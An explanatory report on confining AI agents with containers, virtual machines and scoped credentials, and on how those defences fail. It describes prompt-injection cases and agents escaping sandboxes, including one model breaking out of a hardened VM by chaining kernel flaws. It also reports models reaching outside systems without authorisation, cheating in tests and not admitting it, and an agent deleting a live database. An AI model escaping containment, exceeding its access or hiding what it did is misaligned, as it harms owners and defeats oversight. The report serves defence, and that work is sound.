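# Running AI agents in isolated machines with narrowly scoped credentials, and the limits of the method

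## What is a sandboxed agent, and what is the sandbox meant to prevent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read data and act in other systems. Where a chatbot would only draft an email, an agent with access to a mail account can send it. People use agents to write software, keep calendars, sort messages and pay bills, and most of this work requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act in a service. A sandboxed agent runs in an environment, called a sandbox, that limits which files, programs and networks it can reach. The sandbox may be a separate computer or a virtual machine (VM), which is a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs on a physical computer, called the host. Owners sandbox agents because strangers write much of what an agent reads, and some of them write it to take control of the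 agent.

An agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", as the programmer Simon Willison defines it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and traces the loop for a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The program that runs the agent assembles a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, stored facts about the owner (such as a home town) and the request. The model reads the list and answers with a tool call, here a query to a weather service. The program executes the call, appends the result to the list and gives the longer list back to the model, which calls the next tool. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches its limit on steps.

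The weakness is that this growing list mixes the owner's request with the output of every tool, all as text, and the model has no dependable way to tell which lines carry the owner's authority. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads, which the agent then obeys as if it came from its owner. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example that the company's automated attacker found against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the planted email, follows its instructions, and resigns on the user's behalf. The attacker needs no password because the agent already has the user's access.

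A rule that agents must never act on instructions they find in what they read would stop prompt injection, but it would also stop a good deal of useful work. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent asked to summarise one entry in a software project's issue tracker. That entry depends on another, so the agent summarises both. It has changed its task because of something it read, as also happens in an injection. The difference, they argue, depends on where the text came from and how much it changes the task, and current agents are bad at establishing the source.

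Developers have therefore trained models to recognise planted instructions, with real success. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Even a low success rate could still let some attacks through, because an attacker can repeatedly email thousands of owners at almost no cost. OpenAI judged in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and the later Opus 5 results are compatible with that judgement.

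### Three dangers

A hijacked agent, one following an attacker's instructions, can do whatever its owner equipped it to do. Christodorescu and colleagues collect eleven attacks on real products, most of which need little technical skill. In one, the coding agent Devin read a planted prompt on a site such as GitHub and sent secrets from its working environment to the attacker's server, using its ordinary command-line and browsing tools. In another, a malicious document or website inserted an instruction into the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent the user's conversations to the attacker, even after the user closed the document or website.

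Malicious code is a separate danger because it can do harm regardless of the model's judgement. Some agents install skills, which are packages of written instructions for a job that can also include programs. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills, according to Pirch and colleagues, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. Once an agent runs a program from a malicious skill, the program does what its author wrote it to do, however well the model resists planted text.

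In guidance published that same month, Microsoft described how an attack of this kind could plausibly unfold on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. The attacker publishes a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, perhaps disguised as a utility. A developer installs it, or the agent installs it without asking. The code then collects tokens and looks for files that will steer later runs, such as task lists and schedules. The attacker uses the tokens to act through the services' normal interfaces, so the activity resembles legitimate automation. Finally, the attacker changes settings to keep control, for instance by adding a scheduled task or authorising an outside application.

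Hostile code and hostile text can arrive together, and a planted instruction may lead the agent to install a malicious package, but the two require different checks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) points out that the usual audit of third-party software (pinning the version, verifying the signature and reading the source) catches hostile code but not hostile text. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and then load a README file that contains planted instructions into the model's context.

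The remaining danger is that an agent may cross a boundary without any attacker involved, simply because the boundary keeps it from finishing its task. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox for this reason. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) measured this tendency by giving models routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses and placing something helpful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models. Because the scenarios were designed to tempt models, these rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. They do show that a model that generally behaves well may still exploit a weakness in its sandbox. Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the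 model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic began investigating after OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

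### Microsoft's guidance for OpenClaw

OpenClaw combines all of this in one program, which is why so much of the 2026 security literature is about it. It appeared in November 2025, and by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub. To be useful, it needs the keys to a language model, logins for the owner's accounts, access to local files and third-party plugins. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 published vulnerabilities in its first months, five of them critical. Owners host it themselves, so they have no vendor to protect them from the consequences.

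Microsoft advises treating the program as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keeping it off ordinary personal or work computers. It adds that, for most organisations, the right decision may be not to run it. Anyone who does run it should use a dedicated VM or a separate physical device that nobody uses for daily work. The agent's accounts, tokens and datasets should exist solely for its purpose, contain nothing sensitive, and change regularly. The owner should check its saved instructions for rules that nobody remembers adding and for newly trusted sources. The whole environment should be disposable, and the owner should reinstall it on a schedule and immediately if the agent behaves oddly. Much of the rest of the document maps these steps to Microsoft's own security products, but the basic steps do not require buying any of them.

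The advice assumes that an agent which can browse outside content and install extensions will eventually process malicious input. Microsoft therefore concludes that controls should put containment and recovery ahead of reliance on prevention alone. The progress of models since February has only partly weakened that argument. Newer models obey malicious input far less often, but a hostile program inside a skill can run without the model's agreement. Better resistance to planted text also helps little when the agent's owner delivers the text. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to get the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Because the employee had pasted it, the prompt reached the model as a request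 from its user, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs.

Human supervision is a weak substitute for a sandbox. Claude Code used to ask permission at each step, and users approved roughly 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew.

Wiping and rebuilding a machine after an attack is often more reliable than searching it, because an attacker who has altered a schedule or a memory file leaves no obvious malware to find. But restoring a backup made after the attack will bring the altered file back. Any authorisation the attacker obtained from a mail or cloud provider also survives, because it is on the provider's servers, and the owner has to revoke it there.

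### What each part of the method does

The guidance combines isolation, narrow credentials and the assumption that anything the agent sees may leak. People often call all of this "sandboxing", which hides the fact that the parts act in different places.

Isolating the machine keeps a hostile program, or an agent looking for a shortcut, away from the owner's files, other software and local network. It does not limit what the agent can do in accounts it has valid credentials for. If an agent holds a token with full control of the owner's mailbox, an attacker who hijacks the agent can empty the mailbox without escaping the VM.

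A narrow credential permits only a limited set of actions and data, called its scope, and the service enforces that limit. A mail provider that has issued a read-only token will refuse a request to delete, even from a thief who has copied the token to another computer, where the owner's VM offers no protection. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists least privilege among its design principles. Every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The privileges an agent needs are hard to determine. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can match permissions to it in advance, whereas an agent's purpose changes with every request.

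Owners who assume that data will leak take this into account when choosing what to put within an agent's reach, before it starts. An agent that summarises letters has to read them, so neither the sandbox nor narrowly scoped credentials can withhold them, and the owner can only decide beforehand whether their exposure would be tolerable. Anthropic learned from a flaw in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, that files can leak even when the sandbox works. The sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded the user's other files to that account. The filter let the files through because their destination was on the approved list. Anthropic has since blocked keys other than the sandbox's own.

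An agent can also learn more than its owner meant to reveal. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a trial in which the institute's researchers ran OpenClaw in a sandbox and took initial precautions to conceal their identity. The agent still named the organisation, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research.

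### A household assistant in four compartments

Suppose a household wants an assistant for its correspondence, its bills, a small software project and general questions. It sets up four compartments, each consisting of a sandbox and the credentials and data assigned to it. A single agent with every login would be convenient, but one successful prompt injection would expose everything.

| Compartment | Job | Access | What a hijacker gains |
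|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Reads incoming messages | The mailbox, for reading | The contents of the mail, including any password-reset links |
| Bills | Starts payments | The payment account | Payments, up to whatever limit the bank enforces |
| Code | Edits one repository | That repository | The chance to plant harmful code in one project |
| Web | Browses public pages | No private data | False answers, and a machine from which to contact other sites |

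This division gives the most exposed work, reading web pages that anyone could have written, to the web agent, which holds no private data. The mail agent also reads what strangers write, but it does hold private data, so it remains the weak point. But if a stranger emails it an instruction to pay a false invoice, it cannot do so, because the mail compartment contains no means of payment.

Genuine invoices also arrive by email, and to pay one, the household has to move the amount and the payee from the mail compartment to the bills compartment. Someone in the household can read the message, check the details and type them in, which is safe enough but soon becomes tedious. Another agent could instead read the mail agent's reports and tell the bills agent what to pay, but an agent that can influence every compartment may restore the broad access that the household had divided up.

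## How do containers, virtual machines and separate computers confine an agent, and do they hold?

Every kind of sandbox changes what happens to a program's system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the disk, the memory and the network card. Suppose the code agent in the household's third compartment runs the project's tests, and the test program needs to open a file. It can't do this by itself, so it makes a system call. The kernel checks whether the user who started the program may read the file and, if so, reads it. If the agent runs directly on the owner's laptop, that user is usually the owner, so the program can read almost everything the owner can, including saved passwords and private photographs.

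### One command, five barriers

In a container, the request still goes to the host's kernel. The kernel gives the container a separate list of files, running programs and network connections, so the test program finds the project folder and some system files but not the owner's photographs. A container doesn't have to start a second operating system, so it is ready almost at once and slows the program very little. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that much open-source agent software relies on Docker, the most familiar container system, for its performance and compatibility.

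A program in a container still shares one very large kernel with the host, so a single kernel flaw, or a single setting that gives the container too much privilege, can be enough to let the program out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose advice Marchand and colleagues cite, considers a container alone generally insufficient as a strong boundary. It treats a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the program does not need.

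gVisor, which Google developed, keeps the container but puts a second, smaller kernel between it and the host. This second kernel is an ordinary program. It handles the request to open a file itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker therefore has to find a flaw in gVisor first, and then usually another in something gVisor can still reach. The detour takes time, and Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, notes that it costs most in programs that make many system calls. gVisor also rejects some calls outright, so a program that depends on them may not run.

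When a program in a virtual machine asks for a file, the machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel, finds it on a virtual disk. The guest kernel relies on a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among virtual ones, only for lower-level operations such as fetching a block of data from the real disk. On Linux, the hypervisor usually consists of KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, and a separate program that imitates a disk, a network card and other devices. To escape the virtual machine, an attacker has to find a flaw in KVM or in one of the imitated devices, and often needs control of the guest kernel first.

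A microVM is a virtual machine with only a handful of those devices. Firecracker, which Amazon uses in its cloud, starts one in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory to each, according to SoftwareSeni's *AI Agent Sandboxing Explained*. Kata Containers also uses light virtual machines, but lets operators keep their existing container tools. Preparing the software inside can take much longer than starting the machine. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), which describes an agent sandbox built on Firecracker, reports a test that took 28.5 seconds to download the software, boot the machine and run 13 checks. Operators who cannot wait keep a pool of machines already running. Edera, which sells a competing hypervisor, points out that Firecracker shrinks the program that imitates the devices but leaves the interface to KVM unchanged.

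A full virtual machine imitates a complete computer, with a screen, a keyboard and often sound and USB ports. On Linux, the usual program for this is QEMU, again with KVM. The owner gets an ordinary desktop in a window, can install anything on it, and can save a snapshot to return to later. Escaping requires the same kind of flaw as in a microVM, but there is far more code that could contain one. A full machine also takes longer to start and uses gigabytes of memory and disk.

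On a separate computer, the agent's program shares no kernel, hypervisor or memory with the owner's laptop. Even if it takes over the whole machine, it still has to reach the laptop across the home network, through an account that both computers use, or in a file that someone carries over. For that to happen, a service on another device has to fail or the owner has to be careless. The owner has to buy the second machine, keep it updated, and move work back and forth. A computer rented in the cloud is usually a virtual machine on the provider's hardware. It keeps the agent away from the owner's laptop just as well, and an escape would threaten the provider and its other customers first.

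### Differences between products

The kind of barrier is only a rough guide to its strength. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, installed five sandbox products with default settings on one server and measured how much of the kernel each left exposed. They ran a small data-analysis script a hundred times in each and counted the different system calls the sandbox's software made to the host's kernel. They also checked which of 14 kernel features exploited in past attacks a program inside could reach.

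| Product | Kind of sandbox | Different calls to the host's kernel | Risky features within reach, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Container with a second kernel | 41 | 5 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 7 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 25 | 11 |
| Daytona | Ordinary container | 62 | 11 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | 12 |

The number of calls follows the kind of sandbox, with microVMs lowest and the ordinary container highest, but the number of risky features does not follow this pattern. Arrakis made the fewest kinds of call but left the most features within reach, partly because it lets programs inside use virtualisation functions that most of them will never need. The last column does not show that Arrakis is weaker than a container, because an attacker may not be able to exploit every feature within reach, and the guest's own kernel also affects the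 outcome. However, a buyer who knows only that a product uses a microVM knows little about how its makers configured it.

The makers also decide how quickly fixes reach customers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that, in coordinated disclosures, the underlying projects usually had a fix ready on the day a flaw was announced. The products built on them adopted new versions anywhere from immediately to more than 471 days later. The self-hosted version of E2B had used the same default copy of Firecracker, version 1.14.1, for 399 days. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 that could let a program with full control of the guest crash Firecracker or, under further conditions, run code on the host. Unless E2B had patched its own build, customers who accepted the default in May were still exposed to a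 flaw whose fix had come out in April.

### How many developers use a sandbox

These methods protect only the people who use them. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 38.2% currently ran their agents in a sandbox, 10.3% had stopped doing so, and 51.5% had never started. Prasakis recruited the respondents through personal contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and courses at Georgia Tech, and treats their answers as anecdotal. A third of them worked in security, so the share of developers generally who use a sandbox could well be lower.

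Of those who had never used a sandbox, 60% had not considered it and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Among 33 current and former users, most complaints were practical. Eight had trouble with network connections, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host.

The leading coding agents come with a sandbox. Prasakis lists Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build, whose sandboxes rely on the operating system's controls and therefore share the host's kernel. Since 87% of the respondents used Claude Code, many evidently had a sandbox available and either left it off or did not think of it as one. Products sold as sandboxes differ in how they isolate the agent by default. Docker Sandboxes and E2B put it in a microVM. OpenSandbox shares the host's kernel unless the owner selects a microVM,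 and the version of Daytona that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested used ordinary containers.

### Folders, screens and network cards

Complaints about file sharing and networking matter for security because the obvious way to address them is to connect the sandbox more closely to the host. SideKernel, the sandbox that Prasakis built in response to the survey, runs the agent in a microVM but automatically shares the folder from which the owner starts it, so the agent can read, change or destroy anything there. SideKernel also makes network services that start inside the sandbox available on the owner's computer. This saves the developer a step, but it also lets a hostile program offer services there. Prasakis acknowledges both risks and accepts them so that people will use the sandbox.

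Each virtual device adds code that a hostile program can attack. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes an escape through a flaw in one of QEMU's virtual display devices. QEMU's developers fixed the flaw in version 11.0.0, in April 2026, but did not add the fix to the 10.x versions, which many people were still using. An agent that only runs commands does not need a screen, so its owner can remove this risk by leaving out the display device. Most agents need a network, however, and a virtual network card requires software on the host to pass its traffic along. Ghosh leaves the card out of Tracekit Box. Instead, the agent's traffic goes through a narrow channel to a program on the host, which checks each connection before making it, but data can still leak through an approved destination.

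Shared folders have caused a different kind of failure, in which the sandbox works correctly but the agent's owner is harmed anyway. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published by the security company Pillar, reports seven findings about four coding products: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In several of them, the agent wrote a file inside the project folder, as its sandbox allowed. A program outside the sandbox, such as an extension of the owner's code editor, then read the file as part of the project's settings and ran a command the agent had put there. Developers' tools have run commands from project settings for years, because they need instructions for building and testing each project, and they treat those settings as if a person had written them.

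The remaining findings involved rules that were too loose. One sandbox blocked a list of dangerous operations and allowed everything else, but the list was incomplete. Codex treated a command as harmless because of its name, though it could do harm with certain options. Three of the products let the agent reach a powerful background service on the host and ask it to do things the agent could not do directly. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors issued patches, while Google downgraded the two findings about Antigravity. Google's reason was that an attacker would first have to deceive the user or get them to trust a malicious project. That does make an attack harder, but developers download strangers' projects every day. Pillar sells a product that watches for such handovers, so it has an interest in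 presenting them as a general crisis, and the patches are better evidence than its claims that the flaws were real.

A stronger barrier would not have prevented most of these failures. If the owner's editor opens a folder that the agent can write to, a setting the agent plants there will work equally well whether the agent runs in a container, a virtual machine or a separate computer that synchronises its files. The agent's changes have to be checked as they leave the sandbox. Tracekit Box returns them as a list of proposed edits. A program that the agent cannot reach decides whether to accept each file before the host writes it, and sensitive files need explicit consent. The household could get much of the same protection by opening the code agent's project only inside the sandbox until someone has read the changes.

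### Tests of containers

Researchers have also tested whether models can escape containers by themselves. Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, built 18 containers, each with a known weakness, and told models to read a file on the machine outside. Some weaknesses were careless settings, and others were flaws in the container software or the kernel for which fixes already existed. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container would still be in a second sandbox. The researchers told the models that the goal was to escape, but not which weakness the container had.

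Carelessly configured containers gave little protection against the strongest models of late 2025, which escaped most of those that an experienced professional could escape in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in 40% of runs on problems of medium difficulty and never escaped on the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar. Each tenfold increase in the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

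Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, soon surpassed these results, solving all 18 problems at least once in five tries. It had a budget of 100 million tokens per run, forty times that of the earlier models, so part of the gain may come from longer attempts. Even in its 14 failed tries, the model crashed the sandbox during the attack. In a real deployment, a crash could alert the owner and would end the agent's run.

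The 18 problems measure whether a model can exploit a weakness that somebody has left in place. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) addresses a different question, how often a model can find a weakness in a container where nobody has deliberately left one. Its author, Arnaud Fanthomme, is a scientist at Escape, the security company that sponsored the article. Escape prepared eleven containers, nine with a faulty setting and two properly hardened. One of the hardened two was an ordinary container and the other ran under gVisor. Four Claude models made 63 attempts in all, each with a budget of two dollars.

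Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 escaped from the first eight faulty containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. Haiku, the cheapest model, escaped from the five easiest of those eight, each on its first try, in under four minutes and for less than 30 cents. No model escaped from either of the hardened containers. The stronger models tried between seven and 22 approaches before giving up on a container they could not escape.

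Faulty settings have already helped a real attacker. The security company Sysdig observed an attack in which an AI agent broke into a data-analysis program, then escaped from its container through a control connection that gave it power over the host. The agent then read password files and used a stolen credential to copy all the secrets stored for a cluster of machines.

Giving each container its own kernel removes much of this risk. Edera ran the 18 problems of Marchand and colleagues against its hypervisor and reports in *Container Escape Benchmark* that the hypervisor blocked 16 outright. One of the other two depended on a shared folder that the operator had misconfigured. Edera was testing its own product against attacks that were already public, so the score is a minimum standard for a sandbox and is weak evidence of protection against unknown flaws.

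### An ordinary virtual machine against GPT-5.6-Cyber

The most worrying result concerns virtual machines, which many careful people trusted as a barrier. In August 2026, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, describes telling it to break out of the kind of virtual machine he normally used as a sandbox and read a file on the host. The virtual machine ran on QEMU and KVM, on a computer with Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still receives security updates. The agent could download source code and research papers, build its own tools and call on further agents. Dinaburg expected crashes, so he ran the agent program outside the virtual machine and let it work inside through a remote login. This made cheating possible, but he accepted that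 risk because he could check the final attack.

About an hour after the start, the host froze. The agent had found that the host's kernel contained a flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier. No attack program for the flaw was publicly available, so the agent had written one. Dinaburg counts this as the first of three escapes, although the attack crashed the computer before it could succeed. He was confident that the agent would have got it working after some more revision, which seems likely given what followed.

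Dinaburg installed all the updates Debian offered, and the agent escaped through the software that connects virtual machines to a network. Dinaburg had not known this software existed. The agent combined two flaws. One was publicly known, but the fix had not reached Debian 12. The developers had repaired the other without labelling it a security problem, so nobody had hurried to distribute the repair.

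For the last round, Dinaburg built QEMU and the networking software from the newest source code and left out every feature he did not need. The agent now worked for stretches of about twelve hours. It tried to exploit a known flaw in a printing service on the host, but another of the host's protections stopped it. It also tried to exploit weaknesses in the processor, but found the method too unreliable even though Dinaburg had switched off the usual defences. Eventually it searched the source code for new flaws and escaped by combining four flaws, three of them previously unknown. The fourth already had a fix, but the fix had not reached Debian's kernel because its developers had not recognised the flaw as a security problem.

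Dinaburg concludes that "you can no longer assume a mere VM will contain" a sufficiently advanced agent. The security writer Bruce Schneier introduced the result in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) with the words "It won't work", which is too sweeping for virtual machines in general. Dinaburg also tried the model against Firecracker, and Fame Systems' *Sandboxing Test* (2026) reports that the model crashed the host but did not escape. Dinaburg thought it might have succeeded with more time, and called Firecracker "clearly a much harder target".

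### Why the hardened containers held and the virtual machine did not

A container shares the host's kernel, so it should be easier to break out of than a virtual machine. In these two tests, though, Escape's hardened containers held and Dinaburg's virtual machine failed three times. The results differ mostly because of who the attackers were and how hard they tried.

GPT-5.6-Cyber is a model for finding and exploiting flaws, while Escape used general-purpose Claude models. Dinaburg's agent could study the barrier's source code and had a person to restart the computer after each crash. Escape's models had two dollars each and one tool, which ran commands inside the container. Opus 5 went through ten of the containers three times in 81 minutes for $16.15, or less than three minutes per attempt. In the third round at Trail of Bits, the agent worked for about twelve hours without stopping. Success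 rose steadily with budget in the tests by Marchand and colleagues, so a model's failure to escape within a few minutes is weak evidence that it would fail given a full day.

There were also few attempts. Apart from the three passes by Opus 5, each model seems to have tried the hardened containers once, for about a dozen attempts across the two. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, a dozen straight failures would still be compatible with a one-in-five chance of success. Escape's result is good evidence that correct settings stop an attack that uses few resources by a capable general model, but not that a hardened container would have survived Dinaburg's test. The kernel flaws in that test suggest that it might not have.

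The configuration also weakened the virtual machine. It ran on a developer's everyday computer, which had an old system and had its processor defences switched off, and in the first two rounds it had features that an agent does not need. Every round also involved at least one flaw that was already public or repaired somewhere. Faster updates would have stopped the attacks in the first two rounds and broken the combination that worked in the third. The agent might then have found another combination, but it would have needed more time, which an owner can deny it by regularly replacing the machine.

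This is close to the advice that CyberInsider attributes to Trail of Bits: using a hypervisor designed for isolation, removing devices and network access the agent doesn't need, applying fixes as soon as they are published, starting each job in a fresh environment, and keeping each job short. These are ordinary measures, but they require more work from the owner than installing a virtual machine and leaving it alone, which was reasonable until 2026.

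Defenders can use the same abilities to repair the barriers. The Chinese technology company Tencent used a system of AI agents to help find a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel for about nine years. In one configuration, the flaw let a virtual machine interfere with its host. Help Net Security adds that on four of the five Linux versions Tencent tested, ordinary users could reach the flaw only because a device had been left open to everyone. Such discoveries will eventually make hypervisors safer, but attackers can also learn from them where to look until the fixes reach people's computers.

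### Ability and inclination

In all these tests a person told the model to escape, so they didn't measure whether a model would try on its own. In the tests by Marchand and colleagues, GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. But GPT-5.2 also stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and it used refusal language in nearly half of its runs. Its lower score may therefore reflect reluctance as well as a lack of skill.

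AISI measured inclination more directly by counting how often models cheated in its cybersecurity tests, where cheating meant taking a step that was forbidden or outside the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July that every model cheated at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs. Mythos Preview, the model that could leave all 18 of the faulty containers, cheated in 7.8% of runs, though nobody had asked it to. When questioned afterwards, models often did not admit what they had done.

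A model's behaviour also depends on the company that deploys it. Xbow, whose agents look for security holes in clients' systems, once forgot to switch on an agent's guardrails during a laboratory test. Axios reports that the agent broke into a system, stole credentials and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace.

A model that seldom breaks rules on its own is only partly reassuring to an owner worried about hijacking, because an attacker may use a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber to write a working sandbox escape and hide it in a skill or a software package. The household's code agent might then install the escape program, even if the agent is a modest model that would never try to leave its sandbox on its own.

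## How do narrowly scoped credentials limit what a hijacked agent can do?

Even in a flawless sandbox, an agent can use any credentials it holds. The household's code agent has to send its changes to GitHub, the service that stores the project, so the sandbox lets it connect there with a GitHub token. If the token grants broad permissions, an attacker who hijacks the agent can make it copy the owner's other projects, delete months of work or insert harmful code, all through ordinary requests to an approved address.

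The same thing can happen without an attacker. *The Risks of Unprotected Agents and How to Mitigate Them* (van den Hoven, 2026) describes how an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live product's database during a period when no changes were allowed. The agent had full administrator credentials, which its task did not require. Moving it to a separate computer would not have prevented the deletion, but a read-only credential would have, because the database would have rejected the command.

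### Ways to narrow a credential

Many services issue narrow credentials through OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account. The owner signs in on the service's own page, which lists the permissions the program wants. If the owner agrees, the service issues a token with those permissions. Before OAuth, people gave outside programs their usernames and passwords, according to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in August 2026 that agents have revived this habit, and its *Back to the Future* says people commonly give agents their personal or work credentials.

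A token's scope usually specifies both actions and resources, so one token might allow any change to a single calendar but no access to the rest. Owners need to restrict both, because a read-only token can still expose ten years of messages. A token can also name the service that should accept it, so that other services should reject it if an agent presents it to a dishonest service that then tries to reuse it.

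Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key that the program must use to sign each request, so someone who finds only the token in a log file can't use it. But a hostile program inside the sandbox might find the key too if the agent keeps it in an ordinary file.

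The bills compartment also needs a limit on total spending per day or month, because an agent limited to 100 euros per payment can still make fifty payments in a minute. The bank has to enforce this limit, since a hijacked agent will ignore an instruction to spend carefully. If the bank supports it, an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can narrow the permission to a single payment of a stated amount to a stated payee.

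The owner can also create a separate account for the agent and give it only that account's credential, as Microsoft advises for OpenClaw. The new account starts empty, so the agent can use only what the owner shares with it. This helps even at services that offer no scopes. NIST points out that API keys, the fixed keys programs use to call a service, typically give broad access with no finer control. That access is much less risky when the account is nearly empty. With a separate account, the service's records also show which changes the agent made, and the owner can close the account without losing their own.

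### Two tokens for the code agent

Suppose the owner has 30 repositories on GitHub and is choosing between two tokens for the code agent. One gives access to read and change every repository for a year, and the other gives the same access to a single repository for an hour. Now suppose a hostile program in the sandbox copies whichever token the owner chose and sends it to a thief.

| | All 30 repositories for a year | One repository for an hour |
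|---|---|---|
| What the thief can copy | Every project, with any passwords left in the files | One project |
| Where the thief can plant code | Any project, including ones that other people's software depends on | One project |
| Time left, if the theft happens at a random moment | Six months on average | Half an hour on average |
| If the owner wipes the sandbox but does nothing else | The thief keeps access for the rest of the year | The thief keeps access for the rest of the hour |

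For a quick attack, the number of repositories matters more than the token's lifetime, because a program can copy all 30 in minutes. The lifetime matters more when nobody notices the theft, because a thief with the year-long token can wait until the owner has stopped looking, or come back each month for new work.

Even with the narrow token, the thief has enough time to add a few harmful lines, which remain after the token expires. If the project publishes new versions automatically, those lines may then run with whatever credentials the publishing system holds. The owner can reduce this risk with a GitHub setting that requires a person to approve changes to the main version, as long as the agent's token can't alter that setting.

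Short-lived tokens do little against an attacker who still controls the agent. If tokens last an hour, an agent that works all day needs a new one every hour, and the program that supplies them will keep doing so after the agent is hijacked. Expiry mainly stops an attacker who has stolen a token and lost contact with the agent.

### How a credential broker works

Attackers have already stolen agents' keys in bulk. OpenClaw stored its keys in one unencrypted file that every skill could read. Researchers found 341 malicious skills on its public registry early in 2026, and by February the count had passed 800, roughly a fifth of the registry. According to Auth0, nearly all of them mainly targeted that file. Keys their owners had deleted sometimes survived in backup copies. Auth0 has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because it sells a service that replaces the file with separate, expiring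 tokens, but the attackers' choice of target supports it.

A credential broker removes the key from the sandbox altogether. The broker is a program outside the sandbox that adds the credential to approved requests, so the agent can use a key without ever holding it. In Tracekit Box, the Firecracker sandbox that Ghosh built, a request to GitHub goes through these steps:

1. Before the job starts, the owner gives the real token to the broker on the host, with a rule that the token may go only to GitHub's interface for programs and only in the request's Authorization header, a line reserved for credentials.
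2. Inside the virtual machine, the agent finds a placeholder where the token would normally be. It is a random string that GitHub would reject.
3. The agent's software puts the placeholder in the header and sends the request to the broker, which is its only way out.
4. The broker checks the destination. It holds a request to an unlisted site until a person approves it, and refuses it if nobody does.
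5. If the destination and the header match the owner's rule, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
6. The broker removes any copy of the real token from GitHub's reply before passing the reply to the agent.

Docker's sandboxes work similarly. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the broker looks up the key on the host and overwrites the header, while programs inside the sandbox have access only to a marker such as "proxy-managed". The real keys normally stay in the operating system's password store. On a Linux server without one, Docker saves the keys in a file, and any program that can read the file can copy them.

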